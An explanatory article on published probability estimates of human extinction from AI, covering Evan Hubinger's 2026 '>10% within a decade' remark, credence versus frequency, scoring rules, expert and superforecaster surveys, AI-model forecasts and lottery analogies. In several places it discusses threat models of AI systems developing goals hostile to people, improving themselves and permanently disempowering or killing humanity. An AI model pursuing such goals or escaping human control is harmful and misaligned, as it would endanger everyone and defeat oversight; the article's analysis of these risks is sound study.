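# Probability estimates of human extinction from AI, and whether unprecedented outcomes can be forecast

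## What does it mean to put a probability on human extinction from AI?

An estimate of extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability, usually given as a percentage, that someone assigns to AI killing every human. Researchers, company executives and forecasters have published many such estimates in the 2020s, ranging from near zero to near certainty. One estimate, from September 8, 2026, set off a wide public argument. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want of them), replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally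 think it is >10% within the next decade."

Hubinger's estimate is more specific than most because he named an event (all humans dead), a cause (AI) and a deadline (roughly September 2036). He also presented the figure as his own, and NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* notes that it is not an official Anthropic estimate.

Hubinger's estimate still leaves a lot open. "More than 10%" could mean 11% or 95%. The "it" in his statement refers to a sentence about what AI *could* do, so he might have meant the chance that someone builds an AI able to kill everyone, which must be at least as high as the chance that such an AI does so. Most readers took him to mean the killing itself, and they were surely right. He also didn't say how AI would kill everyone, as GDN Online notes in its reprint of a BBC report, so it is unclear whether a plague that terrorists design with an AI's help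 would count. He clarified a little in a follow-up post, writing that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans at practically all mental work. He expects it to come from AI systems building smarter versions of themselves, which Gaydio quoted him as saying "is happening faster than we thought".

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the posts shocked her and that some of it could be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for a stock market listing. The British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Geoffrey Hinton,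 who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, partly agreed with Hubinger. He told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). But *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that he also said "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A month earlier, Hinton had told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites that remark alongside Hinton's own estimate of 10% to 20%.

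Whether someone can sensibly give a probability of human extinction from AI while saying that nobody knows how to arrive at one depends on what the number represents.

### Frequency, chance and credence

A **long-run frequency** is the share of trials in which an event happens, over many trials under similar conditions. An insurer that has tracked a million drivers for a year can calculate the frequency of accidents among them. Human extinction has no such record because it can happen only once. The count so far is zero, and people could never observe any other count because extinction would leave no one to record it. Nobody has observed even one civilisation that built superintelligence, so a frequency across many such civilisations can only be imagined.

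**Physical chance** is a property of a set-up itself, whether or not anyone repeats it. An atom of radium-226 has about a one-in-two chance of decaying in the next 1,600 years, even though it can decay only once. An event that happens at most once can therefore have a physical chance. Extinction from AI may have one too, which would depend on the present state of laboratories, chips, governments and other factors. On one common view, if the laws of nature are deterministic, that chance is already 0 or 1. The chance of extinction is hard to determine because nobody has a theory comparable to physicists' tested theory of radium for a technology that is still being developed.

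**Credence** is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a dealer shuffles a standard deck and lays one card face down. The card is already fixed and the deal won't be repeated, but a player who hasn't looked should still believe to degree 1/13 that it is an ace. A traditional way to measure someone's credence is to ask at what price they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. A price of ten cents means a credence of 10%. This method is awkward for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. People can have a credence in any claim, and Hubinger's phrase "I personally think" suggests that his estimate was a credence.

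A person's credences should follow the rules of probability. Anyone who gives 10% to extinction by 2036 and 5% to extinction by 2040 has made a mistake, because extinction by 2036 is also extinction by 2040. But these rules don't determine which number to start with. A person at 0.01% and a person at 90% can both be consistent, so evidence has to decide between them. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1980 that someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no inside information on how it turned out, should take that chance as their credence. No such chance is known for extinction from AI, and some people conclude that no single number is justified.

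Once these readings are separated, some complaints about the September statement look stronger than others. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a number is not a statistic, because nobody has measured or calculated anything, and calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". She is right that the number is not a frequency. Hinton would agree, and he can still hold that 10% is a reasonable credence, so his two remarks are compatible. But a credence is not a measurement, and the useful question about a hunch is how much evidence supports it. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone and complains of unwarranted certainty. This criticism does not seem to apply to Hubinger, whose wording is compatible with thinking survival much more likely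 than extinction.

The software engineer Gold (2026) makes a better complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Gold argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Hubinger knows far more than most people about how AI models misbehave, and that is relevant evidence, but it is different from a record of getting probabilities like this one right.

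### Distributions, updating and scoring

The **sample space** is the set of possible outcomes. For one roll of a die, it is the numbers one to six. An **outcome distribution** assigns a probability to each outcome, such as 1/6 for each number on a fair die. For AI in the coming decade, a person might assign 10% to extinction, 15% to survival under permanent AI control and 75% to survival with humans in charge. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering another.

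A **prior** is the credence someone holds before a given piece of evidence comes in, and **updating** is the change they make in response to it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Someone might start with a 10% probability of extinction, or odds of 1 to 9, and then see a promising alignment method fail. If such a failure is three times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. People rarely show such calculations, but they do revise their estimates. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put his estimate above 80% in 2023 and said it had been lower in the past, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It.

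Two people who both say 10% can also differ in how much new evidence should change their estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside a laboratory the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A researcher whose 10% means "I have very little idea" should revise it substantially after one good experiment, whereas someone who gives 10% to one face of a fair ten-sided die will not revise it whatever the news.

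**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 200 days, it should rain on about 20 of them. A **proper scoring rule** is a way of marking forecasts under which people get the best expected score by stating what they truly believe. The best-known example, the Brier score, charges a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a person whose credence is 10%, the expected penalty for saying so is

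0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0.1)² = 0.09

If the same person says 30%, the expected penalty rises to 0.13, and if they say 0%, it is 0.10. Their honest answer has the lowest expected penalty because the rule squares the gap. If the penalty were the gap itself, this person would do best to say 0%, and the rule would reward them for hiding a real worry.

Both ideas require comparing forecasts with outcomes, but only extinction would vindicate a worried forecaster, and it would leave nobody to make the comparison.

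### The event, the deadline and the condition

People in the field call their estimates **p(doom)**, where p is the standard notation for probability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tried to trace the term's origin but could not. He describes it as often a bit tongue-in-cheek, and recalls a San Francisco Bay Area workshop where the icebreaker was to give one's name and p(doom). By December 2023 the New York Times was calling it a "morbid new statistic" sweeping Silicon Valley. The term has no agreed definition, and some speakers mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The safest general definition is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.

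A probability of doom from AI depends heavily on which outcome counts as doom. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* records the views of an unnamed alignment researcher at a major AI laboratory, who gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then. The researcher could truthfully give either figure as their p(doom). The term *existential catastrophe* covers both outcomes, since it means extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Forecasting studies often ask instead about a *global catastrophe*, in which about 10% or more of the world's population dies. Most such events would leave billions of survivors.

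Speakers switch between these events with little warning. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, used the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" when backing Coxon. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be similarly bad. Many in the field would answer lasting disempowerment, but Marks's phrase doesn't specify it. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, avoids this ambiguity by stating at the outset that he means only extinction by AI.

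The probability also depends on the deadline. Harford reports that AI systems in one forecasting project put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, so twenty more years raises the upper bound tenfold. Without a deadline, a figure is very hard to interpret. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% in 2024 "given an undefined time period". Someone who agreed with him exactly about the next thirty years could still give a far smaller number for that period.

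The condition is the easiest part of an estimate to overlook. A conditional probability is the chance that one thing happens if another does. Suppose someone thinks that superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving by 2036, that if it does, it has a 25% chance of killing everyone by then, and that lesser AI poses no such threat. Their unconditional figure is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. They might quote 25% to a colleague who takes superintelligence for granted and 10% to a journalist without having changed their mind. Published figures are often conditional. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, *given* AI that outperforms humans at every task. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board, expects that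 if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will lose control of it for good, and then "most people could die", which is still short of extinction.

Regulation is an especially tricky condition to put on these estimates, because people give them partly to bring regulation about. A forecaster might expect a 30% chance of extinction if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, and think it 60% likely that they act. The unconditional probability is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5%, or 15%. The forecaster could use the 30% to warn against inaction, but the 15% already includes the chance that some people heed that warning. Hubinger's figure has no stated condition, so on a plain reading it is an unconditional forecast like the 15%.

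### What happens to the numbers in the retelling

People often repeat a figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Scher and colleagues quote the earlier version, in which he gave odds of 10% to 25% for things going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Neither wording mentions extinction. A war that killed a billion people would fit both, and so, arguably, would a permanent dictatorship. Yet Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and then lists Amodei under it at 10–25%. A year after its interview, Axios placed the 25% among statements echoing Hubinger's position on extinction. In *P(doom)*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) instead defines the term much too broadly, as the probability of "something bad happening". Amodei's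 statements give only an upper limit on his probability of extinction, which, if he is consistent, should be no higher than his figure for the broader event.

Reports began to alter Hubinger's estimate within a day. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the "more than" and added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in the original post. In a transcript that OPB carries, the American public television anchor Geoff Bennett spoke of "a roughly 10 percent chance" with no deadline and apparently thought the figure was Coxon's own.

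The deadline was the most distorted detail. Shendruk quotes "within the next decade" correctly but restates it a few lines later as "by 2030". The error probably came from Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade", which Fortune (2026) and others printed right next to Hubinger's. Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and date in its headline. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030, while 10% by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over ten years. Hubinger is worried about systems that do not exist yet, so he may well put most of his 10% in the later years. The headline would then overstate his estimate for the years to 2030 by even more.

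## What estimates have been given, and why do they differ so much?

Estimates vary most among individuals who have announced a number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven of them, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who gives less than 0.01%, to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who gives 99.9%. But each person chose their own event and deadline, and people with a dramatic number are probably more likely to announce one. Measuring how far beliefs differ requires asking many people the same question, which researchers have now done several times.

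### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In late 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked 1,321 of them how likely AI progress was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

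Grace and colleagues randomly assigned other respondents slightly different questions. One was about the same outcome but specified a cause, humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. The median answer was 10%, higher than for the broader question. A consistent person's answer to the narrower question can't be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Since the questions were assigned at random, the difference is probably due to the wording. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

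Another version of the question added a deadline of 100 years, and the mean fell only to 14.4%. Either these researchers expect nearly all of the danger within a century, or many of them would have given roughly the same number for any deadline. Grace and colleagues found that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the respondents to a newer survey of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This headline result is a view on policy, which someone could hold whether they put the probability of extinction at 2% or at 80%.

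### Making the two sides argue

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether argument would bring people's estimates closer together. Surveys record what people think before anyone has challenged them. The tournament's 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, or superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in teams that mixed the two. In the fourth stage, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts again.

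Ezra Karger, an economist at the institute, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the aim is to build a record of beliefs about existential risk. Economists have kept a similar record for inflation and growth since the 1960s by regularly surveying professional forecasters. The tournament had separate questions for catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

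AI experts in the tournament gave a median probability of 12% that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and 3% that it would cause human extinction by then. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Anyone who cites "the experts' figure" therefore has to name the event. After months of argument, the experts' median for extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Individuals differed far more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of extinction forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

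Participants may have reached a stalemate partly because they had too many questions and too little time for AI. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and AI as the only subject. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the study, in which people on opposite sides of the dispute worked together to find out why they disagreed. Eleven were AI experts concerned about the risk, and eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, more than a hundred times the sceptics' 0.12%, and neither group changed its estimate much.

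The participants also looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their minds) that would resolve by 2030. They found that most of their disagreement didn't depend on such questions. The median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant had estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points.

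The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about the longer term, specifically how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for even a very advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents.

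The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So a sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% may well think that AI is dangerous, and doubt only that it will cause an existential catastrophe this century.

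### The estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every few months, with new questions each time. The ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was the most recent to cover catastrophic risk, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. The risk question is close to the tournament's. It asks how likely AI is to be the direct cause of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

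The panellists also answered under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began collecting forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of these forecasts. The institute uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, but allows only one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model runs its own web searches and submits a probability with a short rationale and its main sources, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook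 (AIRO)* (2026). The institute repeats this process every week and publishes the median of the four probabilities.

The table shows median forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least about 10% of humanity, with the tournament's figures for comparison.

| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
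| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models (AIRO), September 10, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The four AI models give higher estimates than the panel's experts, by a factor of about 1.6 for 2030, 3 for 2050 and 2.5 for 2100. Nearly all of the difference concerns AI. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the models' median is 19% and the experts' is 10%. Subtracting the AI-caused part leaves about 7% for the models and 5% for the experts, though medians don't subtract exactly. The models' and experts' estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else are roughly the same.

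The median also hides some disagreement among the models. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5%, below the human experts' figure, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so a median of 6% means that Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro must both have given at least 4.5%. Opus 5 was therefore the outlier, and the other three were fairly close together. Replacing one of those three with a newly released model could move the median by a percentage point or more, even if nothing in the world had changed.

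Language models have become very good at forecasting ordinary events, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open problem how far that skill carries over to unusual questions. Their answers may also not be independent of human opinion. Kauk put the 2023 survey's extinction-or-disempowerment question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, with no web access. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk concludes that the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgment. It plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, which the developers' alignment training then shaped.

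Unlike Kauk's models, AIRO's look up current evidence before answering. But they can also find the panel's published medians, and they were probably trained on years of argument about p(doom). Agreement among several models on about 6% is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among people who had each studied the problem separately.

Kauk did find that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, a pattern that copying an average wouldn't obviously produce. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Better reasoning may lead to higher estimates, or the developers of expensive models may train them differently or on different text. Kauk couldn't separate these explanations with the data. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' best guesses, but it raised the upper end of the range they gave.

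### A tenth of humanity, or all of it

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing estimates of different events. Even the launch post for AIRO compares the panel's 2% with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it misreports as a chance of human extinction.

The tournament gives the best measure of how much the death toll matters, because the same people answered both questions. When the question changed from a tenth of humanity dying to nearly everyone dying, the AI experts' median fell to a quarter of its value and the superforecasters' to less than a fifth. The 2023 survey's estimate can't be converted this way, because "extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment" includes an AI takeover that leaves everyone alive but powerless, and excludes a disaster that kills a billion people and from which the rest recover. The panel's question covers the disaster but not the takeover, so the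 match between the AI researchers' 5% and the panel's 5% by 2100 is a coincidence.

The estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The panel also estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about this smaller disaster, although in the tournament they were much less worried about the largest ones. They seem to think AI is likely to do serious damage, but doubt that the damage will grow to hundreds of millions of deaths.

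*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study that MIT researchers ran in late 2025, in which experts answered in several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and judged that, if present trends continue, 18 of the risks each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The paper gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of such an outcome. The other study's threshold for "catastrophic" is the death of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people, so a reader who assumes the word means the same in both studies could misjudge the number of deaths by a factor of 800.

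The threshold doesn't fully explain the difference. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would mean a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, that at least one of the catastrophes happens within five years. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it is at least 10% and probably much higher. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance of an even milder event by 2050, and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 if it comes at all, which together imply about a 16% chance by 2031. Asking about two dozen named risks one at a time probably leads people to give higher probabilities than asking about one event, much as naming a mechanism did in the 2023 survey.

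People also have to decide what counts as caused by AI. The panel's question requires AI to be the direct cause, but if an automated early-warning system gave a false alarm and a nuclear war followed, respondents could reasonably disagree about whether AI directly caused it. In their written reasons, some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others treated nuclear war and pandemics as large risks in their own right. These judgements affect how much of the total risk each person assigns to AI. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow scenario.

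### Who answers

In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk at Harvard University based on the book, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026), using the 2023 survey's question with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the median among AI researchers.

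The added instruction and the two years of AI progress between the surveys may each account for some of that. A second question allows a cleaner comparison because other surveys used the same wording. It asked whether people agreed with a statement, signed by many AI scientists and executives in 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. This isn't a controlled experiment either, since the dates differ and only four of the 89 audience members were undergraduates. But a gap of about 53 points on one campus suggests that a talk with such a title mostly attracts people who already take the danger seriously.

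The talk also had an effect, though a smaller one than the rise in the median from 50% to 70% suggests. People chose from ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine became more worried and none became less worried. Of the ten self-described experts, two became less worried and none became more worried. Kestin and Soares rightly treat the result for experts as weak evidence, since it rests on two people. They also acknowledge that some listeners may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

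People's views on AI risk also affect which professional groups they join. In February 2026, organisers polled people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for nearly the same event. People who think the risk is high are more likely to make a career of reducing it, so the summit respondents' high estimates are partly why they work in the field. They have also thought about the question for longer than most people, which is a reason to take their estimates seriously. Among people who build AI, selection can lower the estimates, since someone who expected the technology to kill everyone might well choose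 another job.

### Medians and means

In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so "AI researchers say 5%" and "AI researchers say 16%" are equally well supported. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. The half of respondents who gave 5% or less contributed at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean, and the other half contributed at least 13.7. About one respondent in twenty gave 70% or more, and this group alone contributed at least 3.5 points.

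Whether the median or the mean is better depends on its use. The median is the middle estimate, regardless of how extreme the others are. The mean gives every estimate equal weight, which is reasonable for an outsider who can't tell who is right. Suppose that nine advisers put the probability of a disaster at 1% and a tenth puts it at 91%. The median is 1% and the mean is 10%. A minister who hears only the median won't learn that one adviser expects a disaster. Hearing only the mean, the minister may take 10% for a typical estimate, although none of the advisers gave it.

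Writers often report one figure without mentioning that they chose it over others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the AI researchers' estimate as a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, omitting the survey's phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Using the mean and omitting the phrase both make the survey look more alarming. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians for its panel, so its headline figures don't show how high the most worried experts' estimates are.

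Even a full list of everyone's best guesses would leave something out, because each person is also unsure. For a quantity such as AI's future share of electricity use, statisticians split the total variation into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts

When the panel launched, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that roughly half of the total uncertainty across all its questions came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, and would have remained even if every expert had come to agree with the average expert.

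### How fast people expect AI to advance

The same experts gave very different answers for the panel's two scenarios, so the selection of respondents can't explain this difference. Their median estimate was five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress for both 2050 and 2100. For 2030 it was more than twelve times higher, at 1% compared with 0.08%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the estimates rise because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

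An unconditional estimate therefore depends on how likely a person thinks rapid progress is. When the panel began in 2025, the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. (The question asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, so reading the answer as a probability is a shortcut.) Ignoring the moderate scenario that the panel also considered, one can combine the forecasts for 2050:

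0.23 × 5% + 0.77 × 1% ≈ 1.9%

This is very close to the 2% the experts gave with no scenario. Someone who accepted the same two conditional forecasts but thought rapid progress 90% likely would get 4.6%.

People do differ that much about how fast AI will advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can, in 2050. The median respondent in the summit poll gave an even chance of AGI by 2033. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025, from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent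 risks. Those at universities were more sceptical than those at companies that AI would then improve itself explosively. The gap between the laboratories' warnings and the panel's medians is probably due in part to disagreement about what engineers will achieve in the next five years.

But speed doesn't explain all of the difference. Evan Hubinger put the chance that everyone would die by 2036 at more than 10%. Even if the panel's experts assume rapid progress, their median for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 is 5%. To reach his estimate, someone who expects the same pace as he does must also believe that very capable AI is far more dangerous than the typical panellist thinks. The panellists' written reasons show one source of disagreement among people who assume the same speed. Some expect smaller AI disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before anything kills hundreds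 of millions of people, while others don't count on getting that warning or on governments using it well.

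## What does the comparison with a lottery show?

People often use games of chance to convey the size of an extinction risk they have already estimated, or to argue that the estimate should be high. The second use requires the game to resemble the actual risk much more closely.

### Conveying the size of a risk

In February 2026 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote one of the standard AI textbooks, criticised governments for letting companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). His remark doesn't include a probability. A revolver with one round in six chambers kills on about 17% of pulls, but Russell's complaint is that private companies are gambling with other people's lives, and it would apply even if the revolver had a hundred chambers. The image can also mislead,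 because people may picture every new AI model as another pull of the trigger. Someone who spins the cylinder before each of four pulls has a 52% chance of dying, whereas Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers a whole decade rather than each new model.

Comparisons with aircraft usually include a number. *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the technologist Aza Raskin asking a television audience to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it see a 10% chance of a crash that kills everyone. The figures match a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two leading AI conferences. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. Raskin's analogy differs from the survey because the respondents had not all built one particular machine, and the outcome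 they were asked about was broader than everyone dying. A version in Axios fits Hubinger's worry about future systems better, because in it Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that the *next* generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

Both versions convey that 10% is an enormous risk when lives are at stake. But they also change what the 10% means. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so a 10% crash rate would mean about 10,000 crashes daily. A passenger who hears such a figure will assume that it was measured, but Hubinger's was not. The comparison also isn't evidence for his figure, since someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million can agree with everything Raskin and Axios imply about planes.

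Lottery comparisons can also convey the size of a probability, usually to show that it is absurdly small. The journalist Dylan Matthews suggested that a person's chance of affecting AI risk might be only 10⁻⁶⁷. Scott Alexander replied on his blog Slate Star Codex that this was stupendously overconfident, and compared it with simultaneous disasters plus two lottery wins in a row. At the lottery odds worked out below, 10⁻⁶⁷ is smaller than the chance of winning nine jackpots in a row.

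### The lottery as an argument

The best-known recent lottery argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on superintelligence since 2001. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, Howe and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, but warn against concluding that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones. They compare this to a lottery player reasoning that their chance of winning must be 50% because they will either win or lose. In their view, most goals an AI could have would be very bad for people, and most states of the world it could aim for would leave no room for human life, so "most of the 'lottery tickets' humanity could draw will be losing numbers". They add that MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

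The comparison is much older than the essay. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls a news story about a new national lottery in Australia. A reporter asked a man on the street about his odds of winning, and he answered, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't."

If the lottery drew 6 numbers from 49, the number of possible draws would be

(49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44) ÷ (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 13,983,816

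The top line is the number of ways to draw six balls in order, and dividing by the bottom line removes the order, which doesn't affect who wins. A ticket covers one combination, so its chance of winning the jackpot is 1 in 13,983,816. Someone who bought one ticket a week would wait about 269,000 years, on average, to win. The man's estimate was too high by a factor of about seven million.

The lottery player went wrong by giving equal probability to winning and losing, when one combination wins and nearly 14 million lose. His reasoning also contradicts itself. If applied to every combination, it would give each a 50% chance of coming up, and the probabilities would add to about 700 million percent. They should add to 100%, because only one combination can come up. The same contradiction arises with AI. A person could say that AI either kills everyone or doesn't, that it either takes permanent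 control of a living humanity or doesn't, and that it either leaves humans in charge or doesn't. These three outcomes exclude one another, but at 50% each, their probabilities would add to 150%.

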